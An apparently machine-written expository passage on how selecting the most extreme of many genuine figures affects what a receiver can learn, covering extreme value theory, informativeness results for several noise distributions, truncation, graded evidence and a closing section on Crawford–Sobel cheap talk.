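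The analyst faces this problem whether she chooses her figure case by case or follows a habit. In the earlier version of the model, she chooses a selection rule before she sees any figures. If the receiver can't observe the rule, the equilibrium condition is the same, because his correction still depends on what he believes she does, not on what she actually does. She avoids the problem only if she can commit to a rule.

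The investor's loss also rises steadily with the gap. Each unit of extra shift adds 2Δ to the variance, so the first small departures from perfect agreement barely raise his loss, and later ones raise it more. In the uniform table, the gap of 0.0004 moves the average figure almost to the top of the range but raises his loss by only about 5 per cent. Most of the harm comes in the last few hundredths of a point, where the figures near the edge run out. The size of the selection shift is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a sender does.

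### What the result assumes

The condition r − β = Δ describes equilibria in which the sender's rule shifts with the data and the receiver subtracts a fixed amount. Haghtalab and colleagues check each strategy against every possible alternative, so these are equilibria, but there may be others in which the sender's choice depends on the numbers themselves. The paper argues that such a rule would be odd when nobody has any prior idea of the state, because no particular number then has any meaning.

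In the earlier version, though, Haghtalab and colleagues show that a rule that uses the values of the numbers as a kind of code can beat every translation-invariant rule when the receiver knows the sender's rule. They consider two examples whose noise has two humps, so that most examples fall well below or well above the state and few fall near it. If the two examples are close together, they probably come from the same hump, and if they are far apart, the state is probably between them. A receiver who sees only the higher example can't tell which is true, but the code can give him a hint. The paper calls such cases pathological, and real senders rarely have such an exact understanding with their audience.

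The assumption of a diffuse prior matters more in practice. An investor who has a rough idea of growth shrinks the debiased figure towards it. With a pool of ten and the prior from the earlier worked example, he gave the debiased figure a weight of about 0.74. The analyst would have to move her figure by about 1.35 points to move his action by one point, so she would aim further beyond what he expects than Δ. Her offset would also depend on the state. In a boom he pulls her figure down towards normal growth, so she would have to aim higher, and in a slump he pulls it up. Her rule would then no longer be translation invariant, and his best correction would no longer be a constant. She would still have a reason to slant more than he expects, but we could not use the simple condition to find where her slant settles.

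Haghtalab and colleagues defend the assumption that the receiver knows Δ by noting that some senders, such as politicians and newspapers, have public leanings. They add that the results would be largely the same if the sender faced a mixed audience, as long as she knew the distribution of its preferences. She would then aim at its average member. The problem is harder when the receiver isn't sure of the sender's leanings, because a high figure could mean either good news or a strong slant.

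Two other assumptions seem less important. Squared loss makes the algebra easy, but Haghtalab and colleagues expect similar results whenever the sender's loss grows faster and faster with distance from her ideal. They also consider a sender who can report anything within a fixed distance of a true figure, for instance by how she frames an example. They expect extreme reports to be noisier than central ones in that case too, since she would still need a real example nearby.

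## How much precision does extreme selection cost?

If an analyst has 100 figures for a growth rate, each with normal noise of variance 1, and always shows an investor the highest, his average squared error is about 0.18. If she knew the true rate and showed him the figure closest to it, his error would be about 0.0003. Both figures are genuine and come from the same pool, and he corrects properly for how each was chosen. His average squared error is still about 600 times larger with the highest figure, because its distance from the true rate is much harder to predict.

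That ratio depends heavily on the shape of the noise. It was about two for the uniform noise in the earlier exact case, but when extreme figures are common enough, the loss grows without limit as the analyst collects more data.

### Why figures far from the state are less precise

The investor can subtract any slant he can predict. He still loses precision because the distance from the analyst's target to the nearest figure she holds changes from quarter to quarter, and he never sees that distance.

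This distance is small where figures are plentiful. In a pool of 100 figures with standard normal noise, about eight on average lie within 0.1 of the state, but only about one lies within 0.1 of a point two above it. About eleven in twelve such pools have no figure within 0.1 of a point three above the state.

Suppose the analyst knows the state and aims at a point δ above it, where the density of the noise is f(δ). Each figure has a chance of about 2z · f(δ) of landing within a small distance z of her target. The chance that all n figures miss is then about e^(−2n·f(δ)·z). This makes the distance to the nearest figure an exponential random variable with mean 1/(2n·f(δ)), and the average square of an exponential variable is twice the square of its mean. In a large pool the nearest figure is about as likely to be above the target as below it, so the misses average out to roughly zero and their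 average square is the variance:

V ≈ 1 / (2n² · f(δ)²)

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation shrinks faster than 1/n² as the pool grows. For a fixed target, doubling the pool cuts the loss to a quarter. Moving the target to where figures are twice as dense has the same effect.

The normal density is highest at the state, at about 0.4, and the formula gives a loss of π/n² there. The loss is 2.7 times as large one point above the state and 55 times as large two points above it. With 100 figures, the loss is about 0.0003 at the state, 0.0009 one point above it and 0.017 two points above it.

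An analyst who cared only about precision would therefore aim at the peak of the noise distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, in a large enough pool, showing the figure closest to the sender's best estimate beats any rule that aims above or below it. The proof requires the noise to be symmetric and strictly single-peaked, with tails that shrink at least exponentially fast.

Lopsided noise may be densest far from its average. Exponential noise, for example, has no lower tail and is densest at its lower limit. If its variance is 1, the lowest of 100 figures has a variance of 0.0001 and the highest has a variance of about 1.6. An analyst who wanted the investor to sell would report the lowest figure and leave him with almost no error, while one who wanted him to buy would report the highest and leave him with a larger error than a random figure would.

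The density formula works only where the pool has several figures on both sides of the target. For a target three points above the state and a pool of 100 normally distributed figures, it gives a loss of 2.5, although a figure picked at random has a loss of only 1. In equilibrium, an analyst with a large pool aims so far out that figures are sparse and she nearly always shows her highest one. Calculating the loss there requires different mathematics.

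### The highest of many draws

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of probability that deals with the largest or smallest of many random draws. For most kinds of noise, the distribution of the average of many draws tends towards a bell curve. Similarly, the distribution of the highest draw, once recentred and rescaled, tends towards one of a few standard shapes if it converges at all. Haghtalab and colleagues rely on this theorem, which they credit to Fisher and Tippett (1928) and Gnedenko (1943).

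For a pool of n figures, L is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. With 100 normally distributed figures, L is about 2.3 points above the state. On average one figure in the pool lies above L, so the highest figure is usually near it. The highest figure varies more when figures thin out slowly above L. If N(s) is the expected number of figures above L + s, the chance that the highest lies below L + s is about e^(−N(s)).

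The easiest case is *Laplace noise*, which consists of two exponential curves back to back, with density ½e^(−|z|). Its upper tail shrinks by the same proportion with every further point, so N(s) = e^(−s) whatever the pool size. The highest figure therefore equals L plus a random amount whose chance of being below s is e^(−e^(−s)). This random amount follows the *Gumbel distribution*, which has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64. A tenfold increase in the pool raises L by 2.3 points, which the investor can subtract, but the variance stays the same.

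A normal tail thins out faster the further one goes. Near L it thins about L times as fast as a Laplace tail, so the Gumbel distribution is squeezed by a factor of L and its variance is divided by L². In a large pool, L is close to √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, which gives

V ≈ π² / (12 ln n)

Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use the same scaling constant, √(2 ln n), and measure how quickly the rescaled maximum approaches the Gumbel distribution. This limit describes the distribution's shape, but the variance in a finite pool must be treated separately. *Concentration inequalities for order statistics* (2012) bounds the variance of normal maxima, and it too gives a scale of 1/L² for the largest absolute value among n draws.

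In the first posted version of *Communicating with Anecdotes*, Haghtalab and colleagues misprint this result, giving the variance as of order π² ln(n)/3, which would grow with the size of the pool. Multiplying π²/6 by the square of their scaling constant, instead of dividing by it, gives this expression. Their conclusion that the variance tends to zero is correct.

The variance of the highest figure falls very slowly as the analyst's pool grows. To halve it, she has to square the size of the pool. The investor's loss is about 0.18 with 100 figures, 0.09 with 10,000 and 0.06 with a million. That last loss is roughly what the investor would get from averaging 16 random figures.

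Some quantities, such as insurance claims and city sizes, have a *power-law* tail, which thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a figure has a ½/(1 + y)³ chance of lying more than y above the state, and the same chance of lying more than y below it. Far out in this tail, the chance drops to an eighth each time the distance doubles. The scatter of the highest figure therefore grows in proportion to its distance from the state, which grows roughly with the cube root of n. Its variance grows roughly with n^(2/3), so making the pool ten times as large makes the variance nearly five times as large. If the tail is so heavy that a single figure has infinite variance, then so does the highest.

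The next table compares four kinds of noise, each scaled so that one random figure has a variance of 1. The last column is for a sender who knows the state and shows whichever of 100 figures is closest to it.

| Noise | Highest of 10 | Highest of 100 | Highest of 1,000 | Closest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.0012 | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |
| Normal | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| Laplace | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.0001 |
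| Power-law | 2.4 | 11 | 53 | 0.00002 |

The Laplace figures settle at 0.82 here because a Laplace draw with density ½e^(−|z|) has a variance of 2, so the scaling halves 1.64.

Further down the table, the highest figure becomes less useful and the closest figure becomes more useful. For a given variance, noise with heavy tails must also place many figures near the state to offset the extreme ones. Of the four noise distributions, the power law therefore gives an analyst the most useful closest figure, but her highest figure is about half a million times worse than her closest. Haghtalab and colleagues calculate that the loss from the closest figure under Laplace noise is exactly 2/n² before scaling. The density formula gives the same number, because the density at the peak is ½.

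### When the sender stops short of the extreme

The table's first three columns show the investor's loss when the sender always picks her highest figure. An analyst with a small preference gap may pick a less extreme figure, which can make the loss much smaller. With 100 normal figures, a gap of 0.03 supports a target two points above the state. The investor's loss is then about 0.015 by direct calculation, slightly below what the density formula gives. This is nearly 50 times the loss from the representative figure but a twelfth of the loss from the highest.

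Whether the sender still shows such restraint as the pool grows depends on the gaps between the top few figures. With normal noise these gaps shrink, so she ends up showing the highest figure.

With Laplace noise, the spacing between figures near the top stays the same as the pool grows. An analyst with a modest gap therefore aims at a point whose distance from L doesn't depend on the size of her pool. On the scale of the table, a gap of 1 gives a loss that settles at about 0.6 instead of 0.82. Beyond a certain number, more figures neither help nor hurt the investor.

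With the power-law noise, the top figures move further apart as the pool grows. An analyst with a gap of 1 stops well before the very top because the scatter there is too large even for her own purposes. She still picks a figure further out each time her pool grows, and the investor's loss rises from about 1 with 100 figures to about 2 with 1,000. These losses are far below the 11 and 53 in the table, but they are no lower than with a randomly picked figure, and they keep rising as the pool grows.

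In the 2024 version of their paper, Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that with heavy-tailed noise, polarisation cancels all the gains from a better-informed sender. They call this a "curse of informedness". With Laplace noise, extra figures stop helping, and with power-law noise, they make things worse. In the first version, they drew the same contrast between normal and Laplace noise and called the Laplace distribution "fat-tailed", although many statisticians reserve that term for tails heavier than exponential.

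### When the sender has to estimate the state

So far the analyst has known the true growth rate, perhaps from research she can't show. If the 100 figures are all she has, she can only estimate it, and her own error reaches the investor whichever figure she picks. His loss then has two parts:

V = average squared error of her estimate + average squared distance between the debiased figure and her estimate

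The two parts add because the sender's estimate already uses everything in the pool, so her choice of figure can't be related to the error that remains in it. With normal noise, her best estimate is the average of the figures, and the first part is 1/n. Only the second part depends on how she selects. The density formula gives only the second part, so a reader who applies it to a sender without outside knowledge has to add the first.

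The table below compares the losses for normal noise with variance 1. The column for the highest figure uses the formula fitted by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), which also gave the standard deviation of 0.586 in the earlier worked example.

| Pool size n | Highest figure | Closest to the state, if she knows it | Closest to her estimate, if she doesn't | Average of all n figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
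| 10 | 0.34 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0.0103 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.000003 | 0.001003 | 0.001000 |

(With ten figures, π/n² would be 0.031. The formula overstates the loss a little in small pools.)

The highest figure has the same variance whether or not the sender knows the state, because she picks it without using her estimate. With 100 figures, sending the highest figure instead of the representative one multiplies the investor's loss by about 600 if the sender knows the state, and by about 18 if she has to estimate it. The second multiplier is smaller only because the representative figure is much less precise in that case.

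The last two columns are almost identical in large pools. If the analyst shows the figure closest to her average, the investor learns nearly as much from that single figure as from all 100. When she shows the highest figure, he loses 0.18, of which only 0.01 comes from the limits of the data and 0.17 comes from her choice of figure. If she knows the state, he can learn far more from a single figure than from the whole pool, because her choice conveys what she knows from elsewhere.

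Estimating the state complicates the proof of the density formula because the analyst's estimate depends on the same figures she chooses among, so the figures near it aren't scattered independently of it. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by examining a narrow strip on each side of the estimate. In a large pool, each strip contains many figures, but rearranging them within the strip barely moves the overall average. The figures near the estimate therefore behave almost as though she had fixed her target beforehand, and the formula still holds.

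In small pools this argument fails, and a slanted rule can be more precise. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a pool of three with uniform noise. The sender's best estimate is then the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures, so the representative figure is always the middle one. If the noise runs from −1 to 1, the middle figure has a variance of 0.20 and the highest has a variance of 0.15. They find that aiming 0.4 above the midpoint does slightly better still, with a variance of about 0.144. Under this rule, the sender shows the middle figure if it is more than 0.8 above the lowest, and otherwise the highest. The midpoint depends only on the two outer figures, so an outer figure is a better guide to it than the middle one, which could lie anywhere between them.

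With uniform noise, the highest figure's advantage shrinks as the pool grows but never disappears. If the analyst doesn't know the state, her most representative figure, the one closest to her estimate, has a variance of 4/[(n + 1)(n + 2)], and the variance of the highest is n/(n + 1) times that. So when she has 99 figures and no outside knowledge, the investor loses about 1 per cent less if she always shows the highest than if she shows the most representative. The result about aiming at the peak doesn't apply here, because uniform noise has no peak.

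## Can a selected example tell more than a random one?

A selected example can be better evidence than a random one. With normal noise, an investor who knows that the analyst showed him the highest of 10 figures has an average squared error of 0.34, compared with 1 for a single figure picked at random. The representative figure would be even better, but a biased analyst won't reliably show him that one. His realistic alternative is often a random figure, because he could look up one industry's growth himself.

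The comparison reverses for some other kinds of noise. If the noise is exponential with the same variance of 1, the highest of 10 figures leaves the receiver with an error of 1.55, compared with 1 for a random figure. Di Tillio and colleagues worked out which kinds of noise favour the selected figure and which favour the random one.

A sender who always wants the receiver to take a higher action shows the highest k of her n examples. Milgrom proved that this is an equilibrium in a model where a salesman reports data about a product to a buyer. If the salesman reports fewer than k pieces of data, the buyer treats each missing one as the worst possible. Replacing a reported piece with a better one raises the buyer's estimate of the product, so the salesman reports the k best, and the buyer is right to assume that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown.

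The proof assumes that a higher example is always better evidence for a higher state, which statisticians call the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Normal, logistic and exponential noise have this property, but power-law noise doesn't, because an extremely high figure may be only an outlier. The results of Di Tillio and colleagues therefore don't cover power-law noise, for which the highest of 10 figures had an error of 2.4 in the earlier table.

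### False approvals and false rejections

The regulator in the earlier example sees one trial result and has to approve or reject a treatment that is either useless, with an effect of 0, or good, with an effect of 2. She can make a *false positive* by approving a useless treatment or a *false negative* by rejecting a good one. Raising her approval threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so to compare two kinds of evidence fairly she should hold one error rate fixed and compare the other.

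Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1 and she allows false positives 5 per cent of the time. With a random result, her threshold is 1.64 and she rejects a good treatment 36 per cent of the time. If the company shows her the best of 10 results, her threshold rises to 2.57 and she rejects a good treatment only 3.5 per cent of the time. With exponential noise, showing her the best of 10 instead of a random result raises her threshold from 3.00 to 5.28 and the rate of false rejections from 63 to 68 per cent.

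One kind of evidence is more *accurate* than another if it gives fewer false negatives at every rate of false positives, whichever two states it is used to tell apart. The statistician Erich Lehmann introduced this comparison in 1988 and showed that when examples equal the state plus noise, accuracy depends only on how close together the percentiles of the noise are.

The regulator's threshold is the 95th percentile of the results a useless treatment would produce. A good treatment shifts every result up by 2, so she wrongly rejects it whenever the noise falls more than 2 units below that percentile. With a random normal draw, this happens 36% of the time. The best of 10 draws varies less, so it happens only 3.5% of the time.

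One distribution is less *dispersed* than another if the distance between any two of its percentiles is smaller than the distance between the same two percentiles of the other. The distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 3.29 for a random normal draw and 1.92 for the highest of 10. With exponential noise, the distance grows from 2.94 to 3.92. Lower dispersion is a stricter requirement than lower variance because it has to hold for every pair of percentiles.

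The stricter requirement gives a more general result than the earlier calculations, which used squared loss and an investor with no prior idea of the state. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a receiver with any prior gains from more accurate evidence in any decision where a higher action benefits him in high states and harms him in low ones. The investor's and the regulator's decisions are both of this kind.

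### Which kinds of noise favour a larger pool

Di Tillio and colleagues' test uses the function −ln F(z), where F(z) is the chance that one example's noise is z or less. This function is high when z is low and falls towards zero as z rises. It is *logconcave* if its percentage rate of decline increases as z rises, and *logconvex* if that rate decreases.

When the sender shows one example, the receiver benefits from every increase in the pool's size if −ln F is logconcave, as it is with normal noise and with logistic noise, which follows a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. He loses from every increase if −ln F is logconvex, as it is with exponential noise. With Gumbel noise, −ln F equals e^(−z), which falls at a constant proportional rate, so the pool's size makes no difference to him.

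A graph of −ln F shows why. The chance that the highest of n figures has noise of z or less is Fⁿ, and −ln(Fⁿ) is n times −ln F. A larger pool therefore stretches the curve upwards by a factor of n. Each percentile corresponds to a fixed height on the curve, which for the median is ln 2, or about 0.69. The stretched curve reaches that height further to the right.

If the tangent at the median covers a short horizontal distance before it reaches the horizontal axis, the curve is steep there, and the percentiles around the median are close together. Stretching the curve multiplies its height and slope by the same n, so this distance stays the same at any given z. The original curve therefore also gives the distance at the new median, which lies further right.

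With normal noise, the tangent to the curve at the median of a random draw reaches zero after a distance of 0.87. For the highest of 10 figures, the median lies 1.5 above the state, and the distance there is only 0.50. With exponential noise, the distance grows from 0.69 to 0.97, and with Gumbel noise it is 1 everywhere. The same argument works for every percentile, so if the curve falls at an ever faster proportional rate, the highest figure becomes less dispersed with each addition to the pool.

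In a 2018 draft of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues explain the result by comparing the two tails of the noise with those of the Gumbel distribution. Selection makes figures from the upper tail more common and figures from the lower tail rarer. The receiver gains if the upper tail is no thicker than the Gumbel's and the lower tail is no thinner. Exponential noise has a similar upper tail but no lower tail. No figure can lie below the state, so a random figure often falls just above it. The highest of many figures is nearly always far above the state, so the receiver loses the information that the lower limit gave him.

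The next table gives the investor's average squared error after he subtracts β, with each kind of noise scaled so that a random figure has an error of 1.

| Noise | Highest of 10 | Highest of 100 | Limit as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Laplace | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gumbel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

With Laplace noise, −ln F is neither logconcave nor logconvex, because it falls at an increasing percentage rate up to the state and at a decreasing rate beyond it. As a result, the investor's error drops to 0.71 with a pool of three figures, then rises slowly to 0.82 as the pool grows. When −ln F has neither property, whether a larger pool is better depends on the decision. For an investor with squared loss, though, the highest Laplace figure is still better than a random one.

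The Gumbel case matters when the sender has to pay for her evidence. Suppose an analyst can buy more figures, and the investor knows what they cost her and works out how many she will buy. Each purchase raises her highest figure, and he subtracts exactly that much more. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a pure rat race in their 2018 draft. The analyst would be better off if she could promise not to buy the extra figures, but he expects her to buy them, so he would underestimate growth if she stopped.

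### Showing several of the highest

When an analyst shows her k highest figures, those figures depend on one another. The second-highest can't exceed the highest, for example. The precision of each figure by itself therefore doesn't determine how much the investor learns from the set, and a larger pool may not make the set more useful even if it makes each figure more precise.

Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a larger pool makes the k highest figures more useful if f/F, the density divided by the cumulative probability, is logconcave. This condition is slightly stronger than the one for a single example, but normal and logistic noise satisfy it. With exponential noise, a larger pool makes the k highest figures less useful, and with Gumbel noise it makes no difference.

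They also consider the mirror image of exponential noise, where no figure can lie above the state and figures are most common just below it. An analyst who wants the investor to buy then shows her highest figure, which gives him all the information in her pool. The state must be at least as high as that figure, and the other figures add nothing to this. Her choice reveals everything only because the noise has this shape. If she wanted him to sell, she would show her lowest figure, and he would be worse off than with a random one.

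The same mathematics applies to auctions, where nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The bidders with the highest estimates of an object's value win, so an outsider who judges demand from the winning bids alone sees only the highest k of n estimates. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if the noise in the bidders' estimates is exponential, each extra bidder makes the winning bids less informative. Economists had generally expected more competition to make them more informative.

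### Why the highest and the lowest can't both hurt

With exponential noise, the lowest figure in the pool is far more informative than a random one. With some noise distributions, including the normal, both the highest and the lowest are. No distribution makes both worse than a random draw for every decision, as Di Tillio and colleagues show in a short proof.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an investor sees the higher or the lower of two figures. If he doesn't know how the coin landed, he has in effect seen a random figure. Telling him can't make him worse off, since he could ignore the information. Once he knows, he has either the higher figure or the lower one, so at least one of these must be at least as useful to him as a random figure.

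If the noise is exponential with a variance of 1, the higher of two figures has a variance of 1.25 and the lower has a variance of 0.25, for an average of 0.75. The remaining 0.25 of the original variance comes from the gap between their means, which are 1.5 and 0.5 above the state. An investor who knows whether he has the higher or lower figure can remove this part by subtracting 1.5 or 0.5.

With symmetric noise, the highest and lowest figures are equally informative, so neither can be worse than a random figure for every decision. When the noise has the monotone likelihood ratio property, a selected figure can therefore be worse than a random one for every decision only if the noise is asymmetric. Many economic quantities are asymmetric. Losses on a loan, for example, can be much larger than gains, so whether a large pool helps the receiver may depend on whether the sender wants to make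 the loans look good or bad.

### What happens in a very large pool

The investor's error can shrink each time the pool grows and still remain large. With logistic noise, it falls towards a limit of 0.50. Di Tillio and colleagues find that he learns the state exactly in the limit if and only if the *hazard rate* of the noise is unbounded. The hazard rate at z is f(z)/(1 − F(z)), which measures how quickly the number of figures above z falls as z rises, as a proportion of that number.

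For standard normal noise, the hazard rate is about 2.4 at two points above the state and 4.2 at four points, and it rises without limit. The few highest figures therefore get closer together as the pool grows. The hazard rate also rises without limit if the noise has an upper bound, as uniform noise does. For exponential, Laplace and logistic noise, it levels off at a constant h. The highest figure in a large pool then behaves like a single figure with Gumbel noise, and the investor's error approaches π²/(6h²).

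This condition neither implies nor follows from the one for a gain at every step. Logistic noise meets the step-by-step condition but not the limit condition. With normal noise whose lower half is cut off, a large enough pool reveals the state, but a larger pool doesn't improve every decision along the way.

The limit also depends on the exact shape of the tail. Di Tillio and colleagues consider noise with density proportional to e^(−|z|^γ). At γ = 1, which is Laplace noise, the error never vanishes, but at any γ above 1, even 1.001, it eventually does. Nobody could distinguish γ = 1 from γ = 1.001 with a realistic amount of data. Convergence is very slow even with normal noise, so for actual pools the table's columns for finite pool sizes are a better guide than the limit.

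An unbounded hazard rate has a simple meaning in terms of evidence. Suppose growth is either 0 or 2. With normal noise, a figure of 2 is about 7 times as likely if growth is 2 as if it is 0, and a figure of 4 is about 400 times as likely. There is no limit to how strong the evidence from one figure can be. With exponential noise, any figure above 2 is 7.4 times as likely in the higher state, whether it is 3 or 30. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, for examples with additive noise and the monotone likelihood ratio property, the hazard rate is unbounded exactly when the strength of a single example is. (These are the odds for one random figure. An investor who sees the highest of n still has to correct for the pool.)

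### Showing only figures above a cutoff

A sender can also tilt the evidence by leaving out everything below a fixed cutoff, which statisticians call *truncation*. Suppose a website publishes a trial result only if it is above 3, and the regulator sees one of these results without knowing how many were left out. Truncation gives her high results, as showing the highest of n does, but it has the opposite effect on what she can learn. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, with normal noise, raising the cutoff always makes her worse off.

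When the company shows the best of its 10 results, that result averages 1.54 for a useless treatment and 3.54 for a good one. The averages are 2 points apart, as they would be for a random result, but the best result varies less around its average.

Truncation instead brings the averages closer together. Published results above 3 average 3.28 for a useless treatment and 3.53 for a good one. These averages differ by only a quarter of a point because in both cases most results above the cutoff are just above it. If the regulator again allows 5 per cent false positives, she rejects a good treatment 78 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when she sees a random result and 3.5 per cent when she sees the best of 10.

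If the noise is exponential and the company publishes only results above a cutoff higher than either possible effect, the published results have exactly the same distribution for a useless treatment as for a good one. The regulator could read a thousand of them and learn nothing from their sizes. She could learn something from their number if she knew how many trials the company had run, but the website doesn't include that.

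A receiver who knows only that a sender shows high figures can't tell how informative they are. He also needs to know whether she chose them by comparing them with the rest of her pool or with a fixed standard.

### Evidence with only a few possible values

The results so far assume that examples can take any value on a continuous scale, but much real evidence falls into a few categories. A reference is favourable or unfavourable, and Farina and colleagues point to credit ratings and restaurant hygiene grades, which use a handful of letters. They prove that with this kind of evidence, if every grade is possible in every state, informativeness falls to zero as the pool grows. A sender with enough examples will find k top grades in any state, so her message doesn't depend on the state.

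Fishman and Hagerty studied the simplest version, with two states, two kinds of evidence and one piece shown. They found that informativeness does not always fall steadily as it approaches zero. Farina and colleagues extended the result to any number of pieces shown and to more than two kinds of evidence.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be in a boom or a slump. The analyst has n figures, each independently good with probability 0.3 in a boom and 0.1 in a slump, and otherwise bad. She shows a good one if she has any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ in a boom and 1 − 0.9ⁿ in a slump.

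| Pool size n | Shows a good figure in a boom | Shows a good figure in a slump | Gap | Belief in a boom after a good figure | Belief in a boom after a bad figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 75% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 50% | under 0.001% |

The gap measures how well the investor can tell the two states apart. If he guesses "boom" after a good figure and "slump" after a bad one, he is right with probability one half plus half the gap, which is 60 per cent with one figure, 71 per cent with five, 66 per cent with ten, and barely more than 50 per cent with fifty.

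Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects of a larger pool. An analyst in a slump is more likely to find a good figure and look like an analyst in a boom. This *imitation effect* weakens good news. As the pool grows from one to five, the investor's belief in a boom after a good figure falls from 75 to 67 per cent. An analyst who still has nothing good to show, however, is more likely to be in a slump. This *revelation effect* strengthens bad news, and the investor's belief after a bad figure falls from 44 to 22 per cent.

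With a pool of five figures, the revelation effect is stronger because the investor still sees a bad figure 38 per cent of the time. With fifty, a bad figure would settle the question, but he sees one only about once in 400 times. In this example, a selected figure tells him more than a random one when the pool has 2 to 15 figures, and less when it has 16 or more.

The starting probabilities determine whether selection helps. Good figures are rare in the example above, so failing to find one among five is informative. If they were common, with a probability of 0.9 in a boom and 0.7 in a slump, the gap would again be 0.20 with one figure but would drop to 0.08 with two and 0.03 with three. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.40 with either one or two figures and falls with more. A receiver should therefore be most willing to let a sender choose when what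 the sender hopes to find is rare.

Showing more examples delays the collapse. Farina and colleagues prove that for a given pool, informativeness rises with k, the number of examples shown, because a receiver who sees the best three examples also sees the best one. Their experiment used four grades. The top grade has a probability of 45 per cent in the high state and 10 per cent in the low state, and the bottom grade has a probability of 10 per cent in the high state and 45 per cent in the low state. They measure informativeness by the correlation between the state and the receiver's action, where 1 means that he always learns the state. The values below are theoretical predictions that assume he corrects perfectly for the selection.

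| Examples shown | No selection (n = k) | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| k = 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

Three examples selected from ten are more informative than three random ones. Three selected from fifty are much less informative than a single random one, because top grades are common enough, even in the low state, that a sender with fifty draws will usually have three.

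These predictions depend on which equilibrium the two sides play. The sender in this model knows the state but can't prove it, and Farina and colleagues show that in some equilibria she reveals nothing, because the receiver would respond to any evidence by assuming the worst. They exclude these equilibria by requiring that better evidence always leads to a higher action. The only remaining outcome is that the sender reveals her k highest examples.

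### How strong the best evidence can be

When a sender picks the strongest example from a large pool, the receiver can infer the state exactly if the noise is normal and with a fixed error if it is exponential. If the evidence comes in only a few grades, the receiver learns nothing. The results differ because each case has a different limit on the strongest evidence a sender could find.

With normal noise, a higher figure is always stronger evidence of a high state, and a high enough figure is almost impossible in a low state. A larger pool makes the analyst more likely to find such a figure. With exponential noise, higher figures eventually stop being stronger evidence. But the scale has no top, so the highest figure in the pool is still higher in a boom than in a slump by the full difference between the states, and the investor keeps some information. With grades, the strength of the best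 evidence is limited and the scale has a top. As the pool grows, analysts in every state reach the top grade, so their messages become identical.

An upper limit on the figures does no harm if it moves with the state. With the uniform noise of the earlier exact case, the highest of many figures lies almost exactly one point above the true growth rate, so the investor can subtract one to find the state. A top grade also does no harm if it can't occur in the low state. Suppose a good figure has a probability of 0.3 in a boom and can't occur in a slump. A single good figure is then proof of a boom, and the gap is 0.30 with one figure, 0.83 with five and almost exactly 1 with fifty.

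The form of a disclosure can therefore matter as much as the evidence behind it. Suppose the company in the regulator's example ran 100 trials with normal noise and showed her the exact result of the best one. If she allowed 5 per cent false positives, she would reject a good treatment less than once in 10,000 times. Now suppose the company can tell her only that at least one trial "passed", meaning its result was above 2. A good treatment would nearly always produce a pass, but a useless one would also produce one 90 per cent of the time. With five trials, a pass would have been useful, because a useless treatment would produce one only 11 per cent of the time and a good one 97 per cent.

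## How does this compare with a sender who can say anything?

Suppose the analyst no longer has to show the investor a real figure. She knows the growth rate and can tell him any number, which he can't check. As before, each loses the square of the distance between the investment and their own ideal, and her ideal is higher than his by Δ. This is Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. The investor can still learn something from her, but only if she speaks vaguely.

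### Why he can't correct an exact claim

If the investor believed the analyst's number, the analyst would add Δ to the truth. If the investor subtracted Δ, she would add 2Δ, and so on. When she could report only true figures, this escalation ended because she ran out of high figures and fell short of her target. A sender who can name any number can always reach her target, so the escalation never ends.

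A more elaborate code doesn't help, because any code that revealed the growth rate exactly would give the sender a reason to misuse it. If growth were 2 per cent, she would use the words meant for 2 per cent plus Δ, and the investor would invest exactly what she wanted.

### Why she names only a range

Suppose growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 per cent, and Δ is 0.05 points, or $50. The analyst uses only three words. "Weak" means growth below 0.133, "moderate" means 0.133 to 0.467, and "strong" means anything higher. The investor acts on the midpoint of the range she names, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733.

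If growth is 0.2, she would like him to act on 0.25. If she says "moderate", he acts on 0.3, which is close. The next word up, "strong", would lead him to act on 0.733, which is much too high even for her, so she truthfully says "moderate".

The lengths of the ranges have to be right for this to work at every growth rate. At the boundary t between two neighbouring ranges, she must be indifferent between the two words, so her ideal, t + Δ, must lie halfway between the two actions. If the lower range has length ℓ and the upper one ℓ′, the actions are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. Setting this equal to t + Δ gives

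ℓ′ = ℓ + 4Δ

Each range is therefore 4Δ longer than the one below it. With q ranges covering a total length of 1, the first has length

ℓ₁ = [1 − 2Δq(q − 1)] / q

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and notes that q ranges are possible only if ℓ₁ is positive. With Δ = 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges would have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four ranges are impossible because the increases alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the total length of 1.

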